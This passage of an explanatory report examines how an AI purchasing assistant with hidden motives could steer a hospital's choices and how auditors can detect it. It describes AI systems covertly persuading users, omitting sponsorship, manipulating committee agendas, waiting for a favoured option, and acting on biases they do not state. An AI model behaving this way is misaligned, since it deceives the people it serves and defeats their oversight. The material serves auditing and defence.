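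An assistant with a hidden motive can still consider quality. Suppose it scores each bid by its value to the hospital, plus fifty cents for every dollar the bid earns the parts company. If these two amounts are uncorrelated, the company gains about $640 per tender, while the hospital loses only about $150 of the $1,420 that the best bid would have given it. The hospital's loss is small because the assistant overrides quality mostly when two bids are nearly equally good. A mild preference can therefore give the company a good share of its possible gain while the hospital still gets pumps close to the best on offer.

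### When one option matters most

Some hidden aims depend on getting one particular option chosen rather than on shifting the average outcome. An assistant might care only about getting one supplier's network-connected pump into the hospital, because of what the connection would later allow. If that pump is among eight acceptable bids, an impartial assistant would pick it about one time in eight, while the biased assistant would pick it every time. Compared with an impartial choice, the biased assistant gains seven-eighths of the value it places on getting the pump in. With a hundred acceptable bids it would gain 99% of that value, and with two it would gain half. The number of acceptable bids therefore matters much less than whether that pump is among them.

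An assistant with such an aim can also wait for the pump to pass. If the pump has a 5% chance of passing in any one tender, the chance that it passes at least once in 40 tenders is 87%. The assistant can choose impartially in every tender where the pump fails, which would leave very little for a statistical test to find. The best-of-N formula describes a steady gain and can badly understate this kind of danger, so the hospital has to ask separately whether any single acceptable purchase would do serious harm if someone wanted it to.

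### How acceptable steps add up

The tenders so far were independent of each other, but more can go wrong when one decision sets the terms for the next. Suppose the hospital renews a service contract every quarter and accepts any renewal that costs no more than 3% above the last one. The price can double after 24 renewals, or six years, without any increase breaking the rule. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each renewal with the original contract as well as the previous one.

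A stricter hospital might accept only changes that are improvements. This rule works if one person judges every change by the same consistent ranking, because a series of improvements cannot leave the hospital worse off by that ranking. The rule can fail when a committee votes. For example, suppose three ward heads are dividing $120,000, and each votes for whatever gives her own ward more. The assistant drafts the proposals, and any money not given to a ward goes to a contract with the supplier the assistant favours. The amounts that follow are in thousands of dollars.

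| Proposal | Intensive care | Surgery | Maternity | Supplier | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | |
| Vote 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | Intensive care, surgery |
| Vote 2 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 | Intensive care, maternity |
| Vote 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 90 | Surgery, maternity |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. After three votes, every ward has less than it started with, and the supplier has $90,000.

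*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves the general result. In its model, policies differ in at least two respects, and each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Unless some policy can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Someone who knows the voters' preferences and writes the proposals can therefore almost always get the outcome she wants. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this to much more general preferences and shows that an agenda can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some available alternative, as happened to the three ward heads.

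A purchasing officer working alone can have the same problem if she replaces the current contract whenever a new one is better on two of three measures, such as price, repair time and warranty. Each measure then plays the role of one of the three voters, and over a series of replacements an assistant could lead her to a contract that is worse than her original one on all three.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, think people overstate these results. A median line divides the voters' ideal points so that no more than half lie on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote can move the outcome away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice its radius. They expect the yolk to be small in most committees, so reaching an extreme outcome would take a long series of proposals that swing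 back and forth across the range of policies. Requiring each proposal to stay close to the last one makes outward movement even harder. If the yolk has a radius of 1 and the outcome is 10 from its centre, a limit of 6 on how far each proposal can move reduces the most the next vote can add to that distance from 2 to about 0.6.

Some of the best protections are ordinary rules of procedure. Many parliaments hold the last vote between the surviving proposal and the status quo. With that rule in the ward example, all three heads would reject the final proposal in favour of the original split. The assistant could still offer two wards slightly more than $40,000 each and send nearly $40,000 to the supplier, less than half of what it took before.

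Voters who think ahead can also protect themselves, provided they see the whole agenda before voting starts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models the opposite case, in which the agenda setter makes one proposal at a time and tailors each to the result of the last vote. If the voters' and setter's preferences meet a condition that holds when people are dividing up resources, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, however sophisticated the voters are and wherever they start. An assistant that drafts its next proposal after each approval has the same advantage, so a committee would be wise to insist on seeing all the proposals before it votes on any of them.

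### What it costs to remove the choice

An assistant with only one permitted option can gain nothing for a hidden aim, but the hospital also loses the benefit of what the assistant knows. The mildly biased assistant that added fifty cents on the dollar still chose pumps worth about $1,270 more to the hospital than those in an average acceptable bid. A clerk who always took the first acceptable bid would get pumps of average value, so a hospital that cares only about quality should keep the biased assistant.

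Economists have studied this trade-off since Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977. A principal has to make a decision that depends on a fact she cannot observe, called the state. An agent can observe it but wants something slightly different, and she cannot pay him to behave. She can only choose the set of decisions, D, that he may take. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets out the problem compactly:

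- y*(θ) = the decision in D that the agent likes best when the state is θ
- the principal chooses D to maximise the average of her own payoff from y*(θ)

In Holmström's standard example, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the hospital, the state is the share of its beds that need a new pump this year, which the assistant can work out from service records that nobody else has time to read. The hospital wants to order for exactly that share. Its loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 produces four times the loss of an error of 0.1. The assistant wants to order for a share that is b higher than the hospital needs. If b = 0.1, it wants to order for 50% of beds when 40% need pumps, and it wants more pumps than there are beds when nearly all of them need one.

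If the hospital lets the assistant order freely, every order is 0.1 too high and the expected loss is b², or 0.0100. The hospital can remove this bias by ignoring the assistant and always ordering for half its beds, but the expected loss then rises to the variance of the state, 1/12 or 0.0833, which is more than eight times as large.

The best permitted set in this example lets the assistant choose any order up to a cap. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the cap as 1−b. This is the order the hospital would choose if it knew only that the assistant had hit the cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states this condition for a wider class of cases. With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and the assistant hits it whenever the true need is above 0.8. The need in those cases averages 0.9, which matches the cap, as the condition requires.

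To find the expected loss, split the range at 0.8. Below it, the assistant over-orders by 0.1 as before, which contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0080. Above it, the order stays at 0.9 while the need runs from 0.8 to 1, which contributes about 0.0007. The total is 0.0087, or in general b² − (4/3)b³. The same formulas give the losses for larger biases:

| Bias b | Full freedom | Best cap | Fixed decision |
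|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap recovers only 13% of the loss, because the assistant still over-orders by the full 0.1 in four cases out of five. Its largest possible error doesn't shrink. At a bias of 0.3, full freedom is worse than a fixed order, but the cap is much better than either. Once the bias reaches 0.5, even with the best cap, the hospital does no better by asking the assistant than by placing a fixed order.

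A set of permitted choices with gaps in it sometimes works better than a cap. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best permitted set for a broad range of biases and finds that a single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Anesi and Seidmann show that gaps help when the state can take only a few values. In their example, a jury that is unsure about murder might compromise on manslaughter. A judge can prevent this by ruling out manslaughter. Similarly, suppose the hospital's true need is always none of its beds, half of them or all of them. If it permits only those three orders, an assistant with a bias of 0.1 picks the right one every time, because the next order up is much further from what it wants. The restriction removes the whole effect of the bias without ever ruling out the right order. This is probably the most useful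 result in this literature for anyone who can offer an AI system a few well-separated options.

All of this assumes that the hospital knows the bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. In the pump example, the hospital doesn't need to know the bias's direction, because a floor of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9 together handle a bias of 0.1 either way. But misjudging its size can increase the loss. A cap of 0.7, which would be right for a bias of 0.3, produces a loss of 0.0153 if the bias is really 0.1, which is worse than having no cap. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should still set one cap for every agent, regardless of bias, rather than offer different terms to tell them apart.

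*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same squared-error model to AI agents whose biases and abilities are both unknown. An agent can hide an ability in a test but cannot fake one. If more capable agents are less biased, the overseer can use test results to decide how much freedom to grant, and she does as well as if she had known everything from the start. If they are more biased, testing does not help, and she can do no better than set the same limits for all agents. Which case holds for real systems is an empirical question.

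An overseer who has no idea what an AI system wants may have to limit how many cases it can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a hospital that knows 40% of its patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. The hospital gives an AI system new data that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how many in each group need treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this. In the worst case, the smaller group is still exactly those patients, but the system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records, and the hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need it. Unlike the purchasing assistant, this system has to lie, but the hospital has no data that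 could expose the lie.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to give the AI system only data that singles out a small group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the data separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI system can cause the hospital to wrongly treat at most 1% of patients. But an honest system can then do little good either. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, and a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, any reduction in the worst possible harm lowers the best possible benefit by the same amount.

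## What experiments show about unstated influences on AI choices

The calculation for the parts company assumed that the assistant has a hidden aim and acts on it. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on real AI models. In some experiments, they gave a chatbot a commercial instruction that users could not see and measured the effect on users' choices. In others, they gave no such instruction and looked for preferences the model already had. The results are most useful to an overseer when the favoured option was a good one, since an ordinary check should catch a bad one.

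### Steering readers between good books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments, with predictions and methods recorded beforehand. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Each reader expected to receive the chosen book. The researchers learned only after the experiments that they could not deliver e-books, and they paid readers the price instead. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

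Whenever a chatbot searched the catalogue, the software returned the five books that best matched its query and marked one of them, at random, as sponsored, so sponsored books matched as well as the others on average. The whole catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade. Someone checking only whether a book suited the request would have had no more reason to reject a sponsored book than any other.

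| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If a reader noticed bias and named the books they thought were promoted, their detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. A reader who noticed no bias scores zero.

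A reader who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing these books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. Instructing the chatbot to persuade readers raised the share to about 60%, or about 40% when it also had to hide what it was doing. The readers were in roughly the purchasing officer's position, since they saw several options and made the final choice. A chatbot choosing for them could have raised the share to 100%, so making the final choice themselves gave them some protection, though less than one might have hoped.

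Labels did not help much either. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the researchers had warned these readers that the chatbot would promote some titles.

Most of the readers who missed the steering never suspected it. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80.1% of the titles they named as promoted were correct. These readers may have had the conversations with the most blatant steering. Still, this is a reason for a hospital to test for favouritism routinely, because its officers may never become suspicious enough to ask for a test.

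The readers do not seem to have ended up with books they valued less. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. A one-dollar offer is a coarse test and could miss a small loss, which is what one would expect if the five books were nearly equal in quality. A small loss would also fit the earlier result that a mild preference can earn the parts company a good deal while costing the hospital little.

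#### What the chatbots wrote

The chatbots made claims about a book's reputation that the catalogue could not confirm, and did so far more often for sponsored books (a gap of 43 percentage points). Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. Unconfirmed and false claims probably do not explain most of the persuasion. The strongest predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book were warnings and caveats about the other books, followed by flat descriptions that gave no reason to read those books. Praise tailored to the reader's tastes was the only kind significantly linked to that choice. These are correlations, because the experiment did not control when the chatbots used each technique.

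A purchasing officer who checks every sentence about the recommended pump would miss most of this. She would confirm that the fifth supplier repairs faults within two days, but would have no particular reason to notice that the assistant had given the second bid one dull line or attached a true but trivial caveat to the seventh.

The experiments covered a single session and a cheap product, and a hospital would presumably examine pumps more carefully than a reader examines a seven-dollar book. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random. A real advertiser could promote whichever acceptable book best suited each reader, which the researchers expect would work even better.

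*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers had told the assistant to push one of the products subtly, without lying, and they varied which one. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. Because the assistant pushed each product to some of the participants, a difference in quality between the products cannot explain the shift.

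In that experiment, 39% of people did not notice the steering. It also worked on those who did, though less strongly. But nobody spent money, and Werner and colleagues measured which product people chose and how attractive they found it, not whether it met their needs. The book experiments are therefore better evidence about steering among acceptable options.

### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

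Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied recommendations that a good check would have stopped. They tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking website. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that customers normally can't see, included a request to favour three sponsoring airlines. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two economy flights with similar times. The ordinary ticket cost between $500 and $699 and the sponsored one between $1,200 and $1,500. Going by the midpoints of those ranges, about $600 and $1,350, the sponsored flight was more than twice as expensive, though the paper describes it as almost twice as expensive.

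Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

Either a $1,000 price limit or a comparison of the two fares would have blocked every one of these recommendations. A reviewer who checked only that the ticket was valid, in economy and for the right day would have approved them all. The experiment therefore mainly shows the danger of reviewing choices against an incomplete standard.

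The result does bear on choices between acceptable options, because a model that will cost a customer $750 to favour a sponsor would presumably also break a tie in the sponsor's favour. The low scores are also less reassuring than they look. Claude 4.5 Opus usually refused to recommend a much more expensive flight, but that does not show what it would have done if the fares had been equal. The hospital's question is closer to the case of equal fares.

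Wu and colleagues also set the website's commission on a sponsored ticket at 1%, 10% or 20%. A model that was trying to make money for the website should have recommended the sponsored flight more often as the commission rose. The models responded inconsistently to the commission, and most were influenced more by how much the extra cost would matter to the customer. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase. Even so, the models seemed more to be obeying an instruction than trying to increase the website's profits.

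In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers, who used GPT-4o to help judge the replies, found no false statements about either flight's price, length or stops. Nobody had told the models to hide the sponsorship, but on average they left it out of 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. A customer who checked the facts in those replies would not have learned why the flight was mentioned. GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time, although Claude almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the customer had asked for.

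Adding another instruction can reduce the problem in some models and worsen it in others. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in many cases recommended it more, at rates above 90%. A hospital that adds such an instruction to its assistant should therefore test whether it works with the model it uses.

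The models did not reliably refuse instructions that could harm users. The researchers told ten of them to promote two payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, whenever this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user then described money trouble, such as being a few hundred dollars short on the rent. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but the other nine suggested them at least 60% of the time. No sensible standard for financial advice would allow these suggestions, so a reviewer would have a fair chance of stopping them.

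Ordinary quality tests may miss a hidden sales instruction because it can have little effect on how well a model does its job. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to serve ads while they answered lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, a drop that a hospital would hardly notice.

### Preferences that nobody is known to have ordered

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the instruction. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) looked for commercial preferences in models that had received no such instruction. They asked seven models to write short programs for 30 kinds of task that usually require an outside company's service, such as sending marketing emails or turning speech into text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,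 Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek's V2.5.

For each kind of task they measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists also use for inequality of income. Sort the *n* providers from least to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of times a model used provider *i*. Then

GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ ÷ (n Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 as its use concentrates on a single provider. The median was 0.80. With ten providers, a score of 0.80 could mean that one appears in 90 of every 100 programs and the other nine share the remaining ten. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google. For cloud hosting, more than 30% of programs across all the models used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft Azure, although Amazon had 32% of the market and Azure had 23%.

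It is less certain that the favoured services were acceptable. The request was for open-source services, but Zhang and colleagues describe Google's speech recognition as a paid service, so some of the most popular picks may not have met the request. The index is also based on which service a program calls, whether or not the program works. Still, many of the choices were probably fine. A developer who wants speech turned into text may not care whose service does it, and would then have no reason to question the choice.

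The same models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program built on Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and it returned a version that used Google's paid service. Across 571,057 responses to requests about existing code, the models switched providers in 2% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. These switches were not acceptable, because the user had asked only for a repair. Simply comparing the services used before and after would catch them, but 87% of the participants in a small human study did not directly notice the change.

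The researchers also tested a smaller set of requests, many of them chosen because they had triggered switches. All seven models switched providers more often when asked for a fair and objective answer, and less often when told to keep the named service.

Nobody outside the companies knows where these preferences came from. Training on public code, in which some services appear far more often than others, seems a more likely source than companies promoting themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash did favour Google in 8 of the 15 kinds of task that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve, but Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, and DeepSeek has no obvious reason to send customers to Google. The preferences don't match market shares, but they could still come from public code, because a service can have many customers and few published examples. All seven models are now old, so a hospital that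 wanted to know about its own assistant would have to repeat the test on the current version.

#### Choices between permitted tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), researchers offered 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks and had them start on the one they chose. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both options were clearly acceptable, because the researchers told the models they could take either.

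One experiment had models choose between working on a short list of items and a list twice as long. Some of the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and some was creative, such as writing crossword clues. For the same amount of output, the models chose the short list more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. An assistant with this tendency might compare the warranties of only three bids when its instructions allowed it to compare three or all eight.

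Another experiment had 20 models choose between pairs of questions. Some questions came from the website Quora, and Wang and colleagues wrote others to draw out the sort of essay models produce when free to write anything. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best, and all 20 ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments low. The researchers scored preferences on the Elo scale used for chess players. A question lost 310 points if its honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which means a model would pick it about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question. If a purchasing assistant shares this aversion and can decide which bids to examine closely, it might neglect the one whose faults its user would least like to hear about.

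Some of the models also strongly preferred whichever option was in a particular position. For six of the 20, position alone could give one of two otherwise equal questions at least a 76% chance of being chosen. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and removed the effect statistically. A hospital that runs each tender once does neither, so the fifth bid could win because it is fifth in the file. That would count as a hidden motive even though it serves no one's interests. Suppliers could exploit it if they learned how the hospital orders its files.

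The models also ranked question types similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between any two models. A second AI model may therefore be a poor source of impartial alternatives, because it may share the leaning the hospital wants to detect.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the usual goals of training do not easily explain them. They argue that a company selling AI labour has no reason to want a model that avoids tedious work. That is plausible, but they had no access to the models from before the companies' later training, so they could not test where the preferences began. AI models also labelled the questions and often disagreed, so an apparent preference about uncomfortable truths may concern something that tends to accompany them. And because the researchers did not ask the models for reasons, the experiments cannot show whether a model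 would have disclosed its preference or hidden it behind a better-sounding reason.

### Advertising in the assistants people use

The persuasive chatbots in the book experiments followed an instruction that the large AI companies say they do not give. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the companies' public statements as of May 2026.

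| Assistant | What the company said |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads may appear below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans. Ads do not influence answers. |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads appear below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads may appear above or below the overview and, in some markets, within it. |
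| Meta AI | The assistant helps people find products, and Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its other services. It does not disclose any paid placement in answers. |
| Perplexity | An algorithm ranks the product listings, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Claude carries no ads, and advertisers do not influence its answers. |

Qiu and Mei found no public record of a working product that auctions space inside generated text, though researchers have designed several such auctions. If the companies' statements are accurate, current practice is much closer to the book experiments' placement-only conditions, where sponsorship had little effect, than to the condition in which 61.2% chose a sponsored title.

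It is hard for anyone outside to confirm the statements. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the situation and π whatever the company has done to promote the product. The first term is the chance that the system recommends the product, or the user selects it, with the promotion, and the second is the same chance without the promotion. The difference between the chatbot that persuaded openly and one that only showed sponsored books first was 61.2% − 26.8%, or about 34 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues could calculate this because they controlled both versions, whereas a customer of a commercial assistant sees only the version that the company runs.

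A promise about advertisers also leaves out other influences on an AI system's choices. Qiu and Mei point out that a company can favour its own products without any payment, and that sellers can, without the company's help, write product descriptions designed to sway an AI system. Such a promise would not cover a bias left over from training either.

These statements concern the companies' own consumer services. A different firm may have built the hospital's purchasing assistant on one of the same models and written the system prompt. The instruction that sent customers to the $1,350 flight was one short sentence, and any firm could add a similar one. Whatever the model's maker has promised, the hospital should ask to see the prompt and have its contract require the vendor to report changes to it.

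### Instructions, leanings and plans

There is now good evidence that AI models will follow commercial instructions that users cannot see, and that they have stable leanings even without such instructions. Neither finding shows a deployed system pursuing a plan of its own through acceptable choices. Such a system would have to change its choices as circumstances changed, so that they kept serving the same end. No one has shown that DeepSeek-V2.5's habit of choosing Google for speech recognition works like that. An experimenter could test for a plan by varying which of two pumps helped the assistant's suspected aim, and checking whether the assistant switched to the pump that helped.

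The test that varied the airline commission came closest to examining a hidden motive, and the models' choices mostly did not follow the commission. However, that test concerned the website's interests, not a goal of the model's own. The case of the deployed model that consulted one individual's views on political questions is closer in another way, because no researcher staged it, but its cause remains unclear.

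These experiments are only weak evidence that no such system exists, since their designers were mostly looking for something else. They do suggest that a hospital should first look for a vendor's instruction or a bias from training, because both are much better documented than a private plan. If either influences every tender in the same direction, it should leave a pattern across many of them.

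## Testing for a hidden preference across many decisions

The simplest way to look for such a pattern is to count how often each supplier wins. But counting takes more decisions than most people would guess, and it can wrongly flag an honest assistant or miss a biased one. A paired test makes a fairer comparison.

### Counting wins

Suppose eight suppliers bid in every tender and each is equally likely to win. Each should then get 12.5% of the contracts. If a hidden preference lifts one of them to 16%, the hospital needs enough decisions to tell the two rates apart. Its auditor might accept a 5% risk of accusing an impartial assistant and want an 80% chance of catching the biased one. With p₀ = 0.125 and p₁ = 0.16, she needs roughly

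n = {[1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)}²

The two constants come from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 80% below 0.842. The calculation gives about 590 decisions. A hospital with 40 tenders a year would take almost 15 years to reach that number. If 25 such hospitals pooled their records, they would reach it in about seven months. Detecting a stronger preference takes far fewer decisions, about 50 if the favoured supplier won 25% of the time.

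The figure of 590 decisions applies only if the auditor suspected this supplier before she looked. If she tests whichever supplier has won most, any of the eight could have a suspicious total by chance. She can allow for that by dividing her 5% risk of a false alarm by eight, but she then needs about 1,050 decisions.

The main weakness of counting wins is that some suppliers deserve to win more often than others, and more data won't fix this. A company that makes better pumps might win 16% of tenders from an honest assistant, and the auditor would wrongly flag it. Favouritism might also raise a company from the 9% it deserves to an equal share of 12.5%, which would look fair. The auditor can adjust for recorded qualities such as price, repair time and warranty, but not for those nobody recorded. She wants to know how often the supplier would have won if its identity had not affected the assistant's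 choices.

### Running the same case twice

With software, she can find out by running the tender again. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of paired test for language models that accept or reject applications. They were looking for factors that sway a model's decisions but that the model does not give as reasons. This is an outside test that counts the model's written reasoning as part of its output. It works as follows:

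1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they write. It doesn't see the tested model's answers. People can add factors of their own.
2. For each factor, another model writes two versions of every application, one with the factor present and one with it removed or reversed. A further model checks these pairs, and the researchers discard any factor whose pairs differ in other ways too.
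3. The tested model decides both versions. Let *b* be the number of applications it accepts only with the factor present, and *c* the number it accepts only with the factor absent.
4. The researchers apply McNemar's test, which compares *b* with *c* and ignores every application where the decision stayed the same. If the factor had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin.
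5. They correct for the number of factors. Testing 100 factors at the 5% level would produce about five false findings in a model with no biases at all, so they divide the 5% by the number of factors tested. This is the Bonferroni correction.
6. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped cases. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop the factor, because the tested model is not hiding it.

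The hospital could do the same with supplier names. Suppose it submits 400 old tenders twice, once with the fifth supplier's real name on its bid and once with an invented name. In 30 tenders the bid wins only under the real name, and in 12 it wins only under the invented one. The real name therefore adds 18 wins in 400, or 4.5 percentage points. The quality of the pumps can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times. A fair coin tossed 42 times gives a split at least this uneven only about 0.8% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the name matters if the auditor tested nothing else. If the name was one of 20 factors tested, the threshold would be 0.25% and the result would fall short.

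Small effects still take many pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate the smallest difference that the test would catch 80% of the time if the decision flips in a fifth of all pairs:

| Pairs | One factor tested (5% threshold) | 50 factors tested (0.1% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

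A paired test is not always less work than counting, but the comparison is fair, and the hospital can run thousands of pairs on old tenders without buying any pumps. Many of the flips in the model's choice come from randomness in how it writes its answer. These flips go both ways and roughly cancel, but they make a real leaning harder to see. Running each version several times would reduce this noise.

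### What the test found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whom to interview for a job (1,336 CVs), which loans to approve (2,500 applications) and which students to admit to a university (1,500 applications). Every model had at least one bias it did not mention. The study produced 52 findings, though several were different wordings of the same factor. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial effects favoured minority applicants. Gemma also approved more loans when the application used formal English.

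In one loan test, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between versions.

Another pair of applications shows why a reviewer would have trouble noticing a hidden preference. A 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Either reaction to that income is defensible, so a reviewer who saw only one of the decisions would have found its reasoning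 sensible.

To learn how often their method misses a bias, the researchers told one Gemma model to base its loan decisions on a particular factor and never to mention it. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. This result is good but limited. The instructions were blunt, and because the researchers took the factors from a list the method had already produced, the trial could not test whether the method would have generated them unprompted.

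In all six misses the effect was present, but the checking model wrongly decided that the reasoning had cited the factor. A hospital should therefore be wary of the sixth step. Under the researchers' rules, even denying that a factor mattered counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant to the loan. An assistant that did this but still acted on the background could be left off the list of hidden biases. The hospital would be safer keeping every factor that changes the choice and recording separately whether the assistant admits it, since a payment from a supplier would be a forbidden consideration even if the assistant disclosed it.

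### A choice among eight, and its price

Approving a loan is a yes-or-no decision, while the purchasing assistant picks one bid from eight. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of choice in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by building a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each type of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels. Because these varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each on the agent's choice from the same set of decisions.

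The effects of position were large. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would pick a product in the top left corner almost nine times as often as an identical one in the bottom right. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A hospital would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model, since earlier results may not apply to the new version.

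A choice rate also may not show how strong a preference is. If the assistant picks the favoured supplier every time at equal prices, the auditor can't tell whether it would pay one dollar more for that supplier or a thousand. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this by showing models two matched products, one with a sales phrase such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers," and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of their conditions, the model chose the favoured product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium needed to offset the preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $32 to $428 on a $2,000 pump.

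The hospital could raise the favoured supplier's price in the same way to measure how much of its money the assistant would spend on the preference. It should put the favoured bid first in half the trials and second in the other half, and look at the two halves separately. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a model that always takes the first option will choose the favoured product exactly half the time under this arrangement. It would look impartial without having compared the products.

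### Testing for commissions

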